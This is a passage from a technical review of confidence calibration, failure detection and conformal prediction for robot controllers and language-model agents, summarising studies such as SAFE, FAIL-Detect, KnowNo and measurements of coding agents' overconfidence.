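Some vision-language-action models produce similar numbers. OpenVLA, an open-source model, assigns a probability to each possible value in a list for every dimension of a movement, such as wrist rotation or gripper opening. It then executes the most probable value in each dimension. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the chosen values to get a single confidence score. They mostly calculate this score before the first movement, when a person can still cancel the run.

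Training teaches the network to predict the next movement in a demonstration, so this score isn't a probability that the task will succeed. If half the demonstrators gripped a mug by the handle and half by the rim, a network that has learned this perfectly gives each grip a probability of about 50%, even though both work. A network that mistakes a sugar bowl for the mug may give 99% to every movement towards the bowl. Multiplying the probabilities of successive movements doesn't give the probability of success either. Over 200 movements at 0.99 each, the product is 0.13, but the robot may still succeed nearly every time, because later movements can correct small errors.

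Zollo and Zemel argue that the two probabilities are still connected, because in familiar scenes a controller tends both to give its movements high probabilities and to succeed, while a low probability can indicate an ambiguous or unfamiliar scene. They treat the score as a proxy that needs testing, and they found it miscalibrated. Scores of this type also do poorly at separating successes from failures. Gu and colleagues tried four of them on held-out simulated tasks, and the average AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.62, not far above chance. π0, another vision-language-action model, doesn't choose from a list of values, so it has no such probabilities to average.

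### Disagreement between networks or passes

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The networks should disagree mainly where the training data leave the answer open, so disagreement is a sign of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one network many times and switching off a random part of it on each pass. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, note that both methods adapt to the individual input but usually need more computation than a single pass.

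The benefit of dropout for image classifiers is uneven. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) found that dropout raised AUROC from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but slightly lowered it on photographs of house numbers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) used 50 passes and measured the error rate among the predictions left after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Dropout often lowered this error rate on ordinary test images. But for one network, on medical images that differed from its training images, dropout raised it from about 6% to 30%.

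Another version of the method works with controllers that generate movements partly at random. The software draws several possible movements for the same image and measures their spread. With ten draws, the best measure of spread in Gu and colleagues' simulations had an average AUROC of 0.71 on held-out tasks. The extra draws made π0 about 1.5 times slower and the related π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. A related method called STAC compares the controller's latest plan with its previous one over the period that both cover. When Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran it with 256 draws in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, it took 1.45 seconds per step, which was too slow for their physical robot.

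Zollo and Zemel vary the instruction instead. A language model rewords it, for example from "pick up the coffee cup" to "grab the mug", and the software averages the confidence scores across the wordings. The robot still executes the movement it computed for the original instruction.

Disagreement between a controller's sampled actions can mislead as a measure of uncertainty. The samples may differ because there are two good ways to grip a mug, or agree because the controller makes the same mistake every time. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) shows that, in language models, taking more samples makes the second problem worse. If a wrong answer has a 60% chance of appearing in each sample, it wins a majority of 3 samples about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 samples about 98% of the time.

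### A second network that predicts errors

A classifier's largest output probability tends to be high even when its answer is wrong, so Corbière and colleagues propose using the probability it gives to the *true* class instead. If this is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the answer is right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the answer is wrong. Between these two values, which are 0.1 and 0.5 for ten classes, the answer could be right or wrong.

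Nobody knows the true class when the classifier is in use, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. They froze the classifier and passed its internal features through five additional layers that output a number between 0 and 1. They trained these layers on the training images, where the true class is known, to minimise the squared difference between the output and the true-class probability. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the feature-extraction layers, so the classifier's own answers didn't change.

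ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the largest output probability in all six comparisons, but only by 0.002 to 0.007. The gains were larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure focused on finding errors. On CIFAR-10, that area rose from 45% to 50%.

A shortage of errors limits ConfidNet, because a classifier that has nearly memorised its training images gives it few mistakes to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a separate 10% of the images, but for one classifier of handwritten digits the error-finding measure fell from 57% to 33%. An accurate classifier also makes few mistakes on a small set of new images. The problem is worse for robots, because a good robot may need hundreds of runs to produce a few dozen failures.

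Later versions changed the training target or the underlying classifier. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) keeps the true-class probability as the target but uses a classifier that learns a distribution over the class probabilities. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) uses ConfidNet to reject doubtful predictions, and reports that making the network deeper did not improve its estimates. Warmsley and colleagues trained their version to output 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one. People who worked with it reported more trust in the classifier.

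Jaeger and colleagues later tested these networks on a wider range of images and found that no method they tried, including ConfidNet, beat plain softmax confidence across realistic kinds of failure. On wildlife photographs, the average error rate among retained predictions was 14% with ConfidNet and 6% with softmax confidence. ConfidNet did better on the medical images. Rounding may also have made softmax confidence look worse than it was in some earlier comparisons, because at the usual 32-bit precision many high probabilities become exactly 1 and their order is lost. For one network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95, a much larger gain than ConfidNet's. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the evaluations published since and likewise concludes that elaborate scores rarely outperform the simple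 ones.

These results don't transfer directly to robots, because a robot controller's softmax confidence refers to a movement, whereas a classifier's refers to the answer being scored. A second network that learns from the outcomes of whole runs therefore has more to add for a robot than it does for a classifier.

### Detectors that read a controller's internal signals

Gu and colleagues' failure detector, SAFE, applies this idea to vision-language-action models. At each step, it takes as input the activity of the controller's last internal layer, before the controller turns that activity into a movement. A network of one or two layers converts the activity into a failure score. One version scores each step separately and adds up the results, while another has a memory of earlier steps. Training requires labelling each run as a success or failure, but not marking when a failed run went wrong.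 The detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on some tasks and tested it on others. In simulation, they held out three of ten long tasks and one task from each of two sets of four. They also ran a physical arm on 13 tasks, such as unfolding a cloth and pressing a button, and held out three of them. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of the 13 tasks.

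One simulator that Gu and colleagues used stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, but lets a failing run continue to the time limit. Failed runs are therefore always longer, and a detector that only counted seconds would have scored perfectly. To correct for this, they cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one.

| Method | AUROC, familiar tasks (simulated) | AUROC, held-out tasks (simulated) |
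|---|---|---|
| Best score from output probabilities | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Best spread of ten sampled movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance to internal signals of past runs | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, adding up steps | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |

(The first row averages two sets of tests and the others average four, because π0 has no output probabilities.) Most of the improvement comes from using the internal signals. Even a simple comparison with stored signals from past successes and failures achieves most of SAFE's gain.

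On the physical arm, no method scored above 0.64 on held-out tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that these tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. A score of 0.64 is a weak basis for leaving the arm unsupervised on a new task.

Because failed runs are scarce, Xu and colleagues train their system, FAIL-Detect, only on successful ones. It measures how unusual the current situation is compared with those runs. In its most consistent version, a network learns to transform observations from successful runs into noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre of that distribution, and its score is the square of its distance from the centre.

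Researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs each, and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, with 50 runs each. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot when they used the best failure score for each setting. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was chosen after the results were known. Most versions raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended, while STAC raised it later.

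The weakness of this approach is that a robot can succeed in unusual situations. Gu and colleagues object that a general-purpose robot constantly meets new tasks, which all look unusual. Even after they adapted Xu and colleagues' preferred score to learn from failures as well, its AUROC in their simulations was 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on held-out ones. The objection matters much less for a robot that folds the same towels every day.

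### Platt scaling

Most of these scores rank runs without giving a success probability. SAFE's summed score, for instance, can exceed 1. Platt scaling is the standard way to convert a score c into a probability after training:

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αc + β)))

The software fits α and β to past runs with known outcomes. It chooses the pair that minimises the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that g gave to the actual outcome. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. The penalty for a failure is 2.3 if g predicted success at 90%, and 4.6 if at 99%.

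Fitting the formula to the 20 runs in the first section's worked example gives α ≈ 2.82 and β ≈ −1.69. The formula then turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.5, the same correction as relabelling by hand. It also corrects values that never occurred in the record, so a new report of 0.75 becomes 0.60.

Platt scaling keeps the runs in the same order as long as α is positive, so, like relabelling, it can't correct a bad ranking. Zollo and Zemel propose a version for robots that fits a separate α and β to each dimension of the movement before averaging, because some dimensions are much better represented in training than others. For example, nearly every demonstration opens or closes the gripper, but fewer rotate the wrist. Since the corrections differ between dimensions, this version can also change the order of the runs.

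### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guaranteed error rate even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. In exchange, it returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The method has four steps:

1. Collect n past cases with known right answers.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the confidence that the system gave to the right answer. A high score means that the system thought the right answer unlikely.
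3. Choose a permitted error rate ε. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take as the threshold the score in place (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 past cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18.

This works because, if all 20 cases come from the same source and their order carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeability, the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 old scores. The set omits the right answer only if its score is above the 18th smallest old score, which puts it in 19th or 20th place. The chance of that is 2/20, or 10%, and ties can only make it smaller.

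The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new case. The 17th smallest score is closer to 90% of the way through the list, but a cutoff there would include the right answer only 17 times in 20, or 85%. A 10% error rate requires at least nine past cases. With eight, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to keep every answer.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the confidence scores. If they are poor, the right answers in past cases have high scores, so the threshold rises and the sets grow. The guarantee still holds, but larger sets are less useful.

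### KnowNo: asking for help when several actions remain plausible

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this method to decide when a robot should ask a person a question. Their system, KnowNo, plans with a language model. In a typical problem, the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. It scores letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. Conformal prediction then removes the options whose probability is below a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

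For example, suppose the 18th smallest of 19 past scores is 0.85, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.62, the metal bowl 0.25 and the other options less than 0.10 each, two options remain and the robot asks which bowl to use. If the plastic bowl had 0.90 and the metal bowl 0.06, the robot would use the plastic bowl without asking.

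If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong step only when the set omits the right one. The error rate for sets is therefore also an error rate for plans.

Plans with several steps need an additional argument, because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues treat a whole sequence as one case and score it by the *lowest* confidence the model gave a correct option at any step. If that lowest confidence is above the cut-off, the confidence in the correct option at every other step is too. The robot can therefore apply the same cut-off one step at a time, and the guarantee still covers the whole sequence.

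They calibrated KnowNo on 400 example scenarios, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. They compared it with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total reaches a target, which they tuned in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans. The results on physical robots were:

| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
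|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%): KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food: simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food: no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen tasks (target 85%): KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of runs |
| Kitchen tasks: simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of runs |
| Kitchen tasks: no help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo met its target for plans in both tests and asked for help less often than the simpler rule, but it asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting runs. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate in an ordinary kitchen could be lower. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, against a target of 85%, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. It doesn't account for failures such as dropping the correct bowl.

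Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen planning test with GPT-3.5, which tended to choose the letters D and E regardless of the question. The plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot would have had to ask for help in 86% of cases.

Later work extended the idea. According to Zollo and Zemel, Lidard and colleagues (2024) applied conformal methods to clarifying questions between robots and people. Yuan and colleagues (2026) deal with uncertainty about movements as well as instructions, and their system can carry out an action, ask a question or request help with the movement. Mouzouni's method does not need output probabilities, which many commercial language models do not provide. He asks the model the same question repeatedly and ranks the answers by how often they appear. A person then checks the most frequent answer on a small sample of questions. If 47 of 50 are right, the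 system's "reliability level" is 47/51, or 92%. He tested the method on language models answering questions, not on robots.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% in the example is an average over new cases like the past ones, not a guarantee for each case or type of case. Suppose that 80% of a robot's instructions are clear and 20% are ambiguous. A system that covers the right answer every time for clear instructions but only half the time for ambiguous ones still meets the guarantee, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

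A robot can meet a 90% success target overall and still be right less often when it acts alone. Out of 100 tasks, it might ask for help in 60 and make all 10 of its permitted errors in the other 40. It would then be right in only 75% of the tasks it did without help.

The average is also taken over possible sets of past cases, so the threshold from any one set can do worse than the average. With 19 past cases, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold will cover the right answer less than 80% of the time across all later use. Ren and colleagues allow for this by making the threshold stricter, so that the target holds for 99% of the possible sets of 400 scenarios, the number they used.

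Failure detectors have an even narrower guarantee, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. SAFE and FAIL-Detect both use a version of conformal prediction that sets a threshold curve over the length of a run, based on the scores of past successful runs. With a permitted error rate of 10%, a new successful run has at most a 10% chance of ever crossing the curve. A detector that never raised an alarm would also meet this guarantee.

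When the permitted false-alarm rate is 10%, the probability that an alarm signals a real failure can be well below 90%, although Gu and colleagues describe an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" of 1 minus the permitted rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs succeed, 90 of these trigger a false alarm, and the detector catches 70 of the 100 failures. Only 70 of the 160 alarms, or 44%, are then real.

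### When conditions change

The proof depends on the new score being equally likely to take any place in the list, which is no longer true under distribution shift. If the 19 past cases come from a tidy kitchen and the robot moves to a cluttered one, the new scores will tend to be higher and land in the last two places more than 10% of the time. In the worst case, every new score is above every old one and the sets never contain the right answer. Collecting 10,000 more cases in the tidy kitchen would not help.

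Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to held-out ones. The false alarm rate was close to the permitted rate in two of five sets of tests and too high in the other three. No competing method kept to the permitted rate in all five either.

Xu and colleagues tested alarm thresholds from normal runs under changed conditions. In simulation, the thresholds still worked well when the researchers moved a camera up by 10 cm during the run. On the physical robot, they started with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. The thresholds then worked less well for most methods, and some methods flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Many of these successful runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some justification.

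They fixed this by calculating a separate threshold curve for each setting from successful runs in that setting. This restores the condition that the proof needs, and improved the results. However, someone must know in advance which settings the robot will meet and collect successful runs in each. Collecting successful runs is hardest where the robot usually fails.

As a next step, Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the permitted error rate during use. A common, similar method adjusts the threshold itself after every case. For a permitted error rate of 10%, the software might raise the threshold by 0.045 whenever the set omits the right answer and lower it by 0.005 whenever the set contains it. The two movements cancel out only if there is one miss for every nine hits. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't drift far beyond that range, so the miss rate over 1,000 cases must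 be within about 2 percentage points of 10%, in whatever order the cases arrive. Zollo and Zemel cite a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that applies conformal online adaptation to robots learning by imitation.

This guarantee needs no exchangeability, but it is weaker in other ways. It applies only over the long run. Over 100 cases, the same calculation allows an error of about 21 points, which is too large to be useful during a robot's first week in a new kitchen. The threshold rises only after misses, so some failures have to happen first. The software must also be given the right answer after each case, even when the robot acted without asking anyone.

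## Tests that compare machine confidence with results

In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that modern image classifiers were overconfident, which suggested that making networks more accurate had worsened their calibration. Minderer and colleagues tested newer classifiers in 2021 and found that the more accurate ones were often better calibrated.

If the later finding also held for robots, engineers could improve success rates and expect calibration to improve too. Zollo and Zemel tested four vision-language-action models, and the finding held for two of them. They measured confidence as in the previous section, by the average probability that the controller gives to the movement it has chosen.

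### Before the first movement

The four models were OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA, all with extra training for LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does household tasks. A typical instruction in the Spatial suite is to pick up the bowl between the plate and the ramekin. In the Object suite, the arm puts a named item in a basket. In Goal, it does tasks such as opening a drawer, and in the suite called 10, it may have to put two items in the basket.

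Every suite has ten tasks, and the arm tried each one from 50 starting arrangements, which makes 500 trials. Two compressed versions of OpenVLA, run on three of the suites, brought the total to 22 combinations of model and suite, or 11,000 trials. Zollo and Zemel read the confidence before the arm moved. The table gives the success rate and then the ECE for the uncompressed models:

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | 10 |
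|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 83%, 0.088 | 88%, 0.060 | 76%, 0.151 | 53%, 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86%, 0.113 | 94%, 0.046 | 85%, 0.129 | 77%, 0.175 |
| UniVLA | 97%, 0.162 | 96%, 0.082 | 96%, 0.116 | 93%, 0.134 |
| NORA | 89%, 0.099 | 96%, 0.210 | 88%, 0.065 | 67%, 0.184 |

The compressed versions of OpenVLA had an ECE between 0.057 and 0.161, close to the full version's on the same suites.

OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated on the suites where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend. Zollo and Zemel suggest, but did not test, that the models' design explains the difference. OpenVLA and MolmoAct learn a probability for each dimension of the movement, while UniVLA and NORA choose from compressed codes that stand for several dimensions at once, so their probabilities may be less closely related to success. UniVLA's success rates also lie within four points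 of each other, too narrow a range to show much of a trend.

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but for the most successful models the success rate does. UniVLA completed 97.2% of its Spatial trials. Even if it had reported 100% confidence every time, it would have been overconfident by only 2.8 points, so at least 13 of its 16 points of error must be underconfidence. By the same reasoning, at least 17 of NORA's 21 points of error on Object are underconfidence. A monitor that called a person whenever these models' confidence was low would interrupt many successful runs.

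OpenVLA, by contrast, is mostly overconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE) across the four suites rose from 0.17 to 0.25 when Zollo and Zemel replaced the average of the probabilities with the highest one, and fell to 0.16 when they used the geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average. If nearly all of its error is overconfidence, adding the ECE to the success rate gives its average confidence, which is between 91% and 94% on every suite. Its success rate ranged from 53% to 88%. So OpenVLA probably had similar confidence on every suite and was well calibrated where the tasks were easy enough. Zollo and Zemel checked for this and concluded that the match between average confidence and average success explains only part of the trend.

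Reporting the suite's success rate on every trial, like the constant report in the first section's worked example, would give a lower (better) Brier score than the model's own confidence in all 22 combinations. For OpenVLA on Spatial, the scores are 0.142 for the constant report and 0.150 for the model. The comparison slightly favours the constant report, since nobody knows the success rate beforehand, but a few dozen practice runs would give a decent estimate. The trial-by-trial variation in the raw confidence scores is therefore of very little use until somebody corrects it. In a related check, Zollo and Zemel gave every trial the model's average confidence for the suite, and the Brier scores generally changed only slightly.

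### During the task

A robot's confidence estimates should be more reliable partway through a task than at the start, because it has seen more by then. Zollo and Zemel measured calibration at 100 points through each run, for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three task suites. In all six cases, calibration error dropped sharply until about the middle of the task, then levelled off or rose back towards its starting value. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed runs was also usually widest near the middle. UniVLA showed a similar pattern.

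The late deterioration occurs because the score measures the probability the controller gives to its next movement, not the chance of completing the task. Once the arm has knocked over the bottle, the chance of completing the task may be close to zero, but the controller can still give a high probability to closing the gripper or returning to the rack. A direct estimate of success would fall at this point.

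Averaging all the confidence scores since the start of the run improved the Brier score throughout the task but generally made ECE worse. Failed runs ended up with lower averages than successful ones, but the averages were still far too high. In the least confident group near the end of the run, confidence remained high even though almost no run succeeded. Platt scaling could probably correct much of this overconfidence, because the averages were already useful for ranking runs.

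These findings are hard to apply during a run because "halfway" means half of the run's eventual length, which isn't known until the run ends. If failed runs last longer than successful ones, as they did in one of the simulators in the previous section, the halfway point also comes later in a failed run. Zollo and Zemel suggest estimating progress from earlier runs or from the camera images, but leave the design of a monitor that does this to future work.

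The researchers illustrate a stopping rule with a task in which a robot arm puts a wine bottle on a rack. The rule stops the arm if confidence falls into the lowest 10% for that stage of the task while the gripper is touching an object or within a few inches of one. In one trial, confidence fell between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the rule would have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle down. In another, confidence began below the threshold but recovered while the arm was still clear of everything, so the rule would not have interrupted a successful run. In a third, confidence dropped during the grasp, and the rule would have stopped an arm that went on to succeed. The researchers picked these trials by hand and judged the distances themselves, so the trials don't show how often the rule would help.

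### Rephrased instructions and separate corrections

Zollo and Zemel averaged confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, generated by a language model. This cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) by about 40% on Spatial (from 0.088 to 0.053) and Object (from 0.060 to 0.036), and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. The other models, tested only on Spatial, improved little, and MolmoAct's ECE rose slightly. Using more rewordings generally lowered the error, and two other ways of prompting the language model for them also worked.

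Brier scores improved much less, for example from 0.150 to 0.145 for OpenVLA on Spatial. The averaging seems mainly to bring overall confidence closer to the success rate, and always reporting the success rate would have scored slightly better, at 0.142.

The rewordings often changed OpenVLA's movement as well as its confidence. Its first movement matched the original in all six motion dimensions for only 10% to 43% of rewordings, depending on the suite. The differences were mostly small, and the decision to open or close the gripper was the same more than 99% of the time. But the averaged score partly describes movements that the arm never makes, and the argument for using it is the measured drop in error.

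Correcting each dimension separately also helped. The ECE of single dimensions differed by up to a factor of two, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst. Zollo and Zemel fitted the corrections to 100 trials, tested them on the other 400, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. Applying Platt scaling to each dimension beat a single correction for the whole movement in every comparison, in some cases by almost 20%. The method works only for models such as OpenVLA and MolmoAct, whose outputs correspond to particular dimensions. It also needs 100 trials with known outcomes, which take minutes to collect in a simulator and days on a physical arm.

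All of these measurements come from simulation, on tasks for which the models had extra training. The simulator has no worn motors, delayed signals or people walking past. The method also doesn't work with controllers such as π0, which have no output probabilities. *VLAConf* (2026) works with both types of controller by deriving a success probability from a frozen controller's internal features, and it includes tests on a real robot.

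*CalVLA* (2026) addresses the cause, the lack of outcomes in imitation training, by training the controller further on the results of runs. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task when they are about the same fraction of the way through, and adjusts the controller until its movement probabilities are higher for the successful ones. This changes the controller itself, so users have to recheck its success rate as well as its confidence.

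### Confidence in words

A language model can state how likely it is to succeed. Zollo and Zemel point out that current vision-language-action models mostly can't, because they lack a flexible text interface and can't be expected to answer questions about their own movements. Agents that use a language model for planning can still be asked for an estimate. *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) studied such agents in open-ended simulated environments, using prompts that asked them to evaluate their uncertainty about what they saw and did, and other procedures that gave them more room to reason. These procedures helped all the models, but calibration and success rates still varied considerably between models.

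*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) asked language-model agents for their confidence at every step of simulated household tasks. Before special training, the two agents completed 20% and 37% of the tasks. Their stated confidence ranked successes above failures fairly well across different tasks, with an AUROC of 0.88 and 0.74. Between runs of the same task, the AUROC was only 0.65 in each set of results. Counting the steps taken so far did better, at 0.75 and 0.68.

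Much of the agent's apparent self-knowledge was therefore knowledge about the tasks. An agent can know that finding an apple is easier than heating it and putting it in the fridge, even if it doesn't know how its own run is going. This is enough for a dispatcher choosing between tasks, but for one deciding whether to interrupt a run, the elapsed time would have been more useful than the agent's reports.

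### Software agents before, during and after a task

The largest recent tests of stated confidence use software agents that repair code, because automated tests can grade the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs that typically involve several files. For each attempt, a separate run of the same model estimated the chance of success from the task alone, the work in progress, or the finished repair. This separate run could read files but not run code.

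| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Same, with instructions to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Same, with instructions to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

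Every average estimate is far above the success rate. Surprisingly, the agents ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the repair than after, but the differences in AUROC are well within chance for 100 tasks. It is even unclear whether GPT beat guessing, since its AUROC of 0.62 has a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible repair draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent gave 45% beforehand because it couldn't be sure of the name of a browser setting. It gave 82% after seeing a tidy repair, but the repair failed.

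Asking the assessor to look for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad repairs, so the effect was much the same as subtracting 12 points from every estimate. Platt scaling reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt, but only by giving estimates close to 35% most of the time. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, which would be a real improvement in telling the two apart if it holds up in a larger sample. The bug-finding prompt also costs more, at $0.52 per assessment instead of $0.23.

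Having a second model from another company judge the work did not reliably correct overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both remained overconfident about all the repairs. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

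Confidence during the work changed quite differently from that of the robot arms. The assessor's estimates fell as it saw more of the run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. Estimates fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. At three quarters, Claude was underconfident by 10 points and no better at telling which runs would succeed than it had been earlier.

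Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend on 500 easier repair tasks. They asked ten models for an estimate after every action, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked their runs significantly better at the end than at the start. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also questioned the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues questioned a fresh run that read the record. Nobody has yet established which of these differences explains the opposite trends, so an engineer can't assume that a software agent's confidence estimates improve halfway through a task, as OpenVLA's did.

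Another experiment by Barkan and colleagues shows how overconfidence can reduce earnings. They offered each model a series of nine small programming jobs, with $1 for a success and a $1 penalty for a failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per job offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs regardless of its earlier results, and made roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth job and began to make money.

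Sonnet's stated confidence fell only a little, and it ranked the jobs no better than before, but it acted more cautiously at a given level of confidence. All the models made decisions roughly consistent with the probabilities they stated, so the losses came mainly from poor estimates. Sonnet's results suggest that a record of recent failures can improve what an agent does without making its reports more accurate, and that a user who sees only the reports would miss the change.

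### Better calibration without better discrimination

The models in these coding studies are now a generation or more old. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from a longer period, early 2024 to mid-2026. Each agent did every task five times and rated its confidence after finishing. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds.

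Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models among the best on both τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and was worse in some of the newest models. Both calibration and discrimination were somewhat worse on GAIA's harder questions.

A rising success rate can improve an agent's calibration without improving its discrimination, even if the agent still assesses itself the same way. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.30 if it completes 60% of its tasks and 0.05 if a later version completes 85%, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have deliberately trained for calibration, which may well be true, but their results don't show how much of the improvement came from such training and how much from higher success rates.

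On at least one kind of task, people are much better than models at judging which of their own answers to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and human experts could predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Both were right about 20% of the time. Experts were right in about 5% of cases when they rated an outcome as hard to predict without running the experiment, and in about 80% when they rated it as easy. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated the outcome and however confident they said they were. Predicting experiments is very different from robot tasks such as delivering parcels, but the experts' ratings show that the questions contained signs of which answers to trust, so a lack of such signs can't explain the models' results.

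### When the grader is wrong

All of these measures depend on the recorded outcome being correct. If an agent does a task correctly and reports high confidence but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, it looks overconfident. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 for their main results. When they compared these with results for the full set, the agents' confidence was much closer to their measured success on the 26 tasks.

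Errors in an answer key can worsen an agent's scores even when the agent itself hasn't changed. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 100% confidence on those and 0% on the rest. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 1. If a faulty key marks 10 of its correct results as failures, the agent's 100% reports appear to be right only 70 times out of 80, so its ECE rises to 0.10. Its AUROC falls to 0.83 because 10 of the 30 recorded failures have the same confidence as the recorded successes.

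A test that accepts wrong work can also make an overconfident agent look calibrated, and this is harder to notice because people rarely dispute a pass. Removing tasks with ambiguous instructions is harder to justify than removing tasks with wrong answer keys. If a customer's request has two reasonable readings, an agent that picks one and reports 95% confidence is probably overconfident, so removing the task discards a fair test. There are also only 26 clean tasks, and they may differ from the others in difficulty. The improvement therefore can't all be attributed to grading error.

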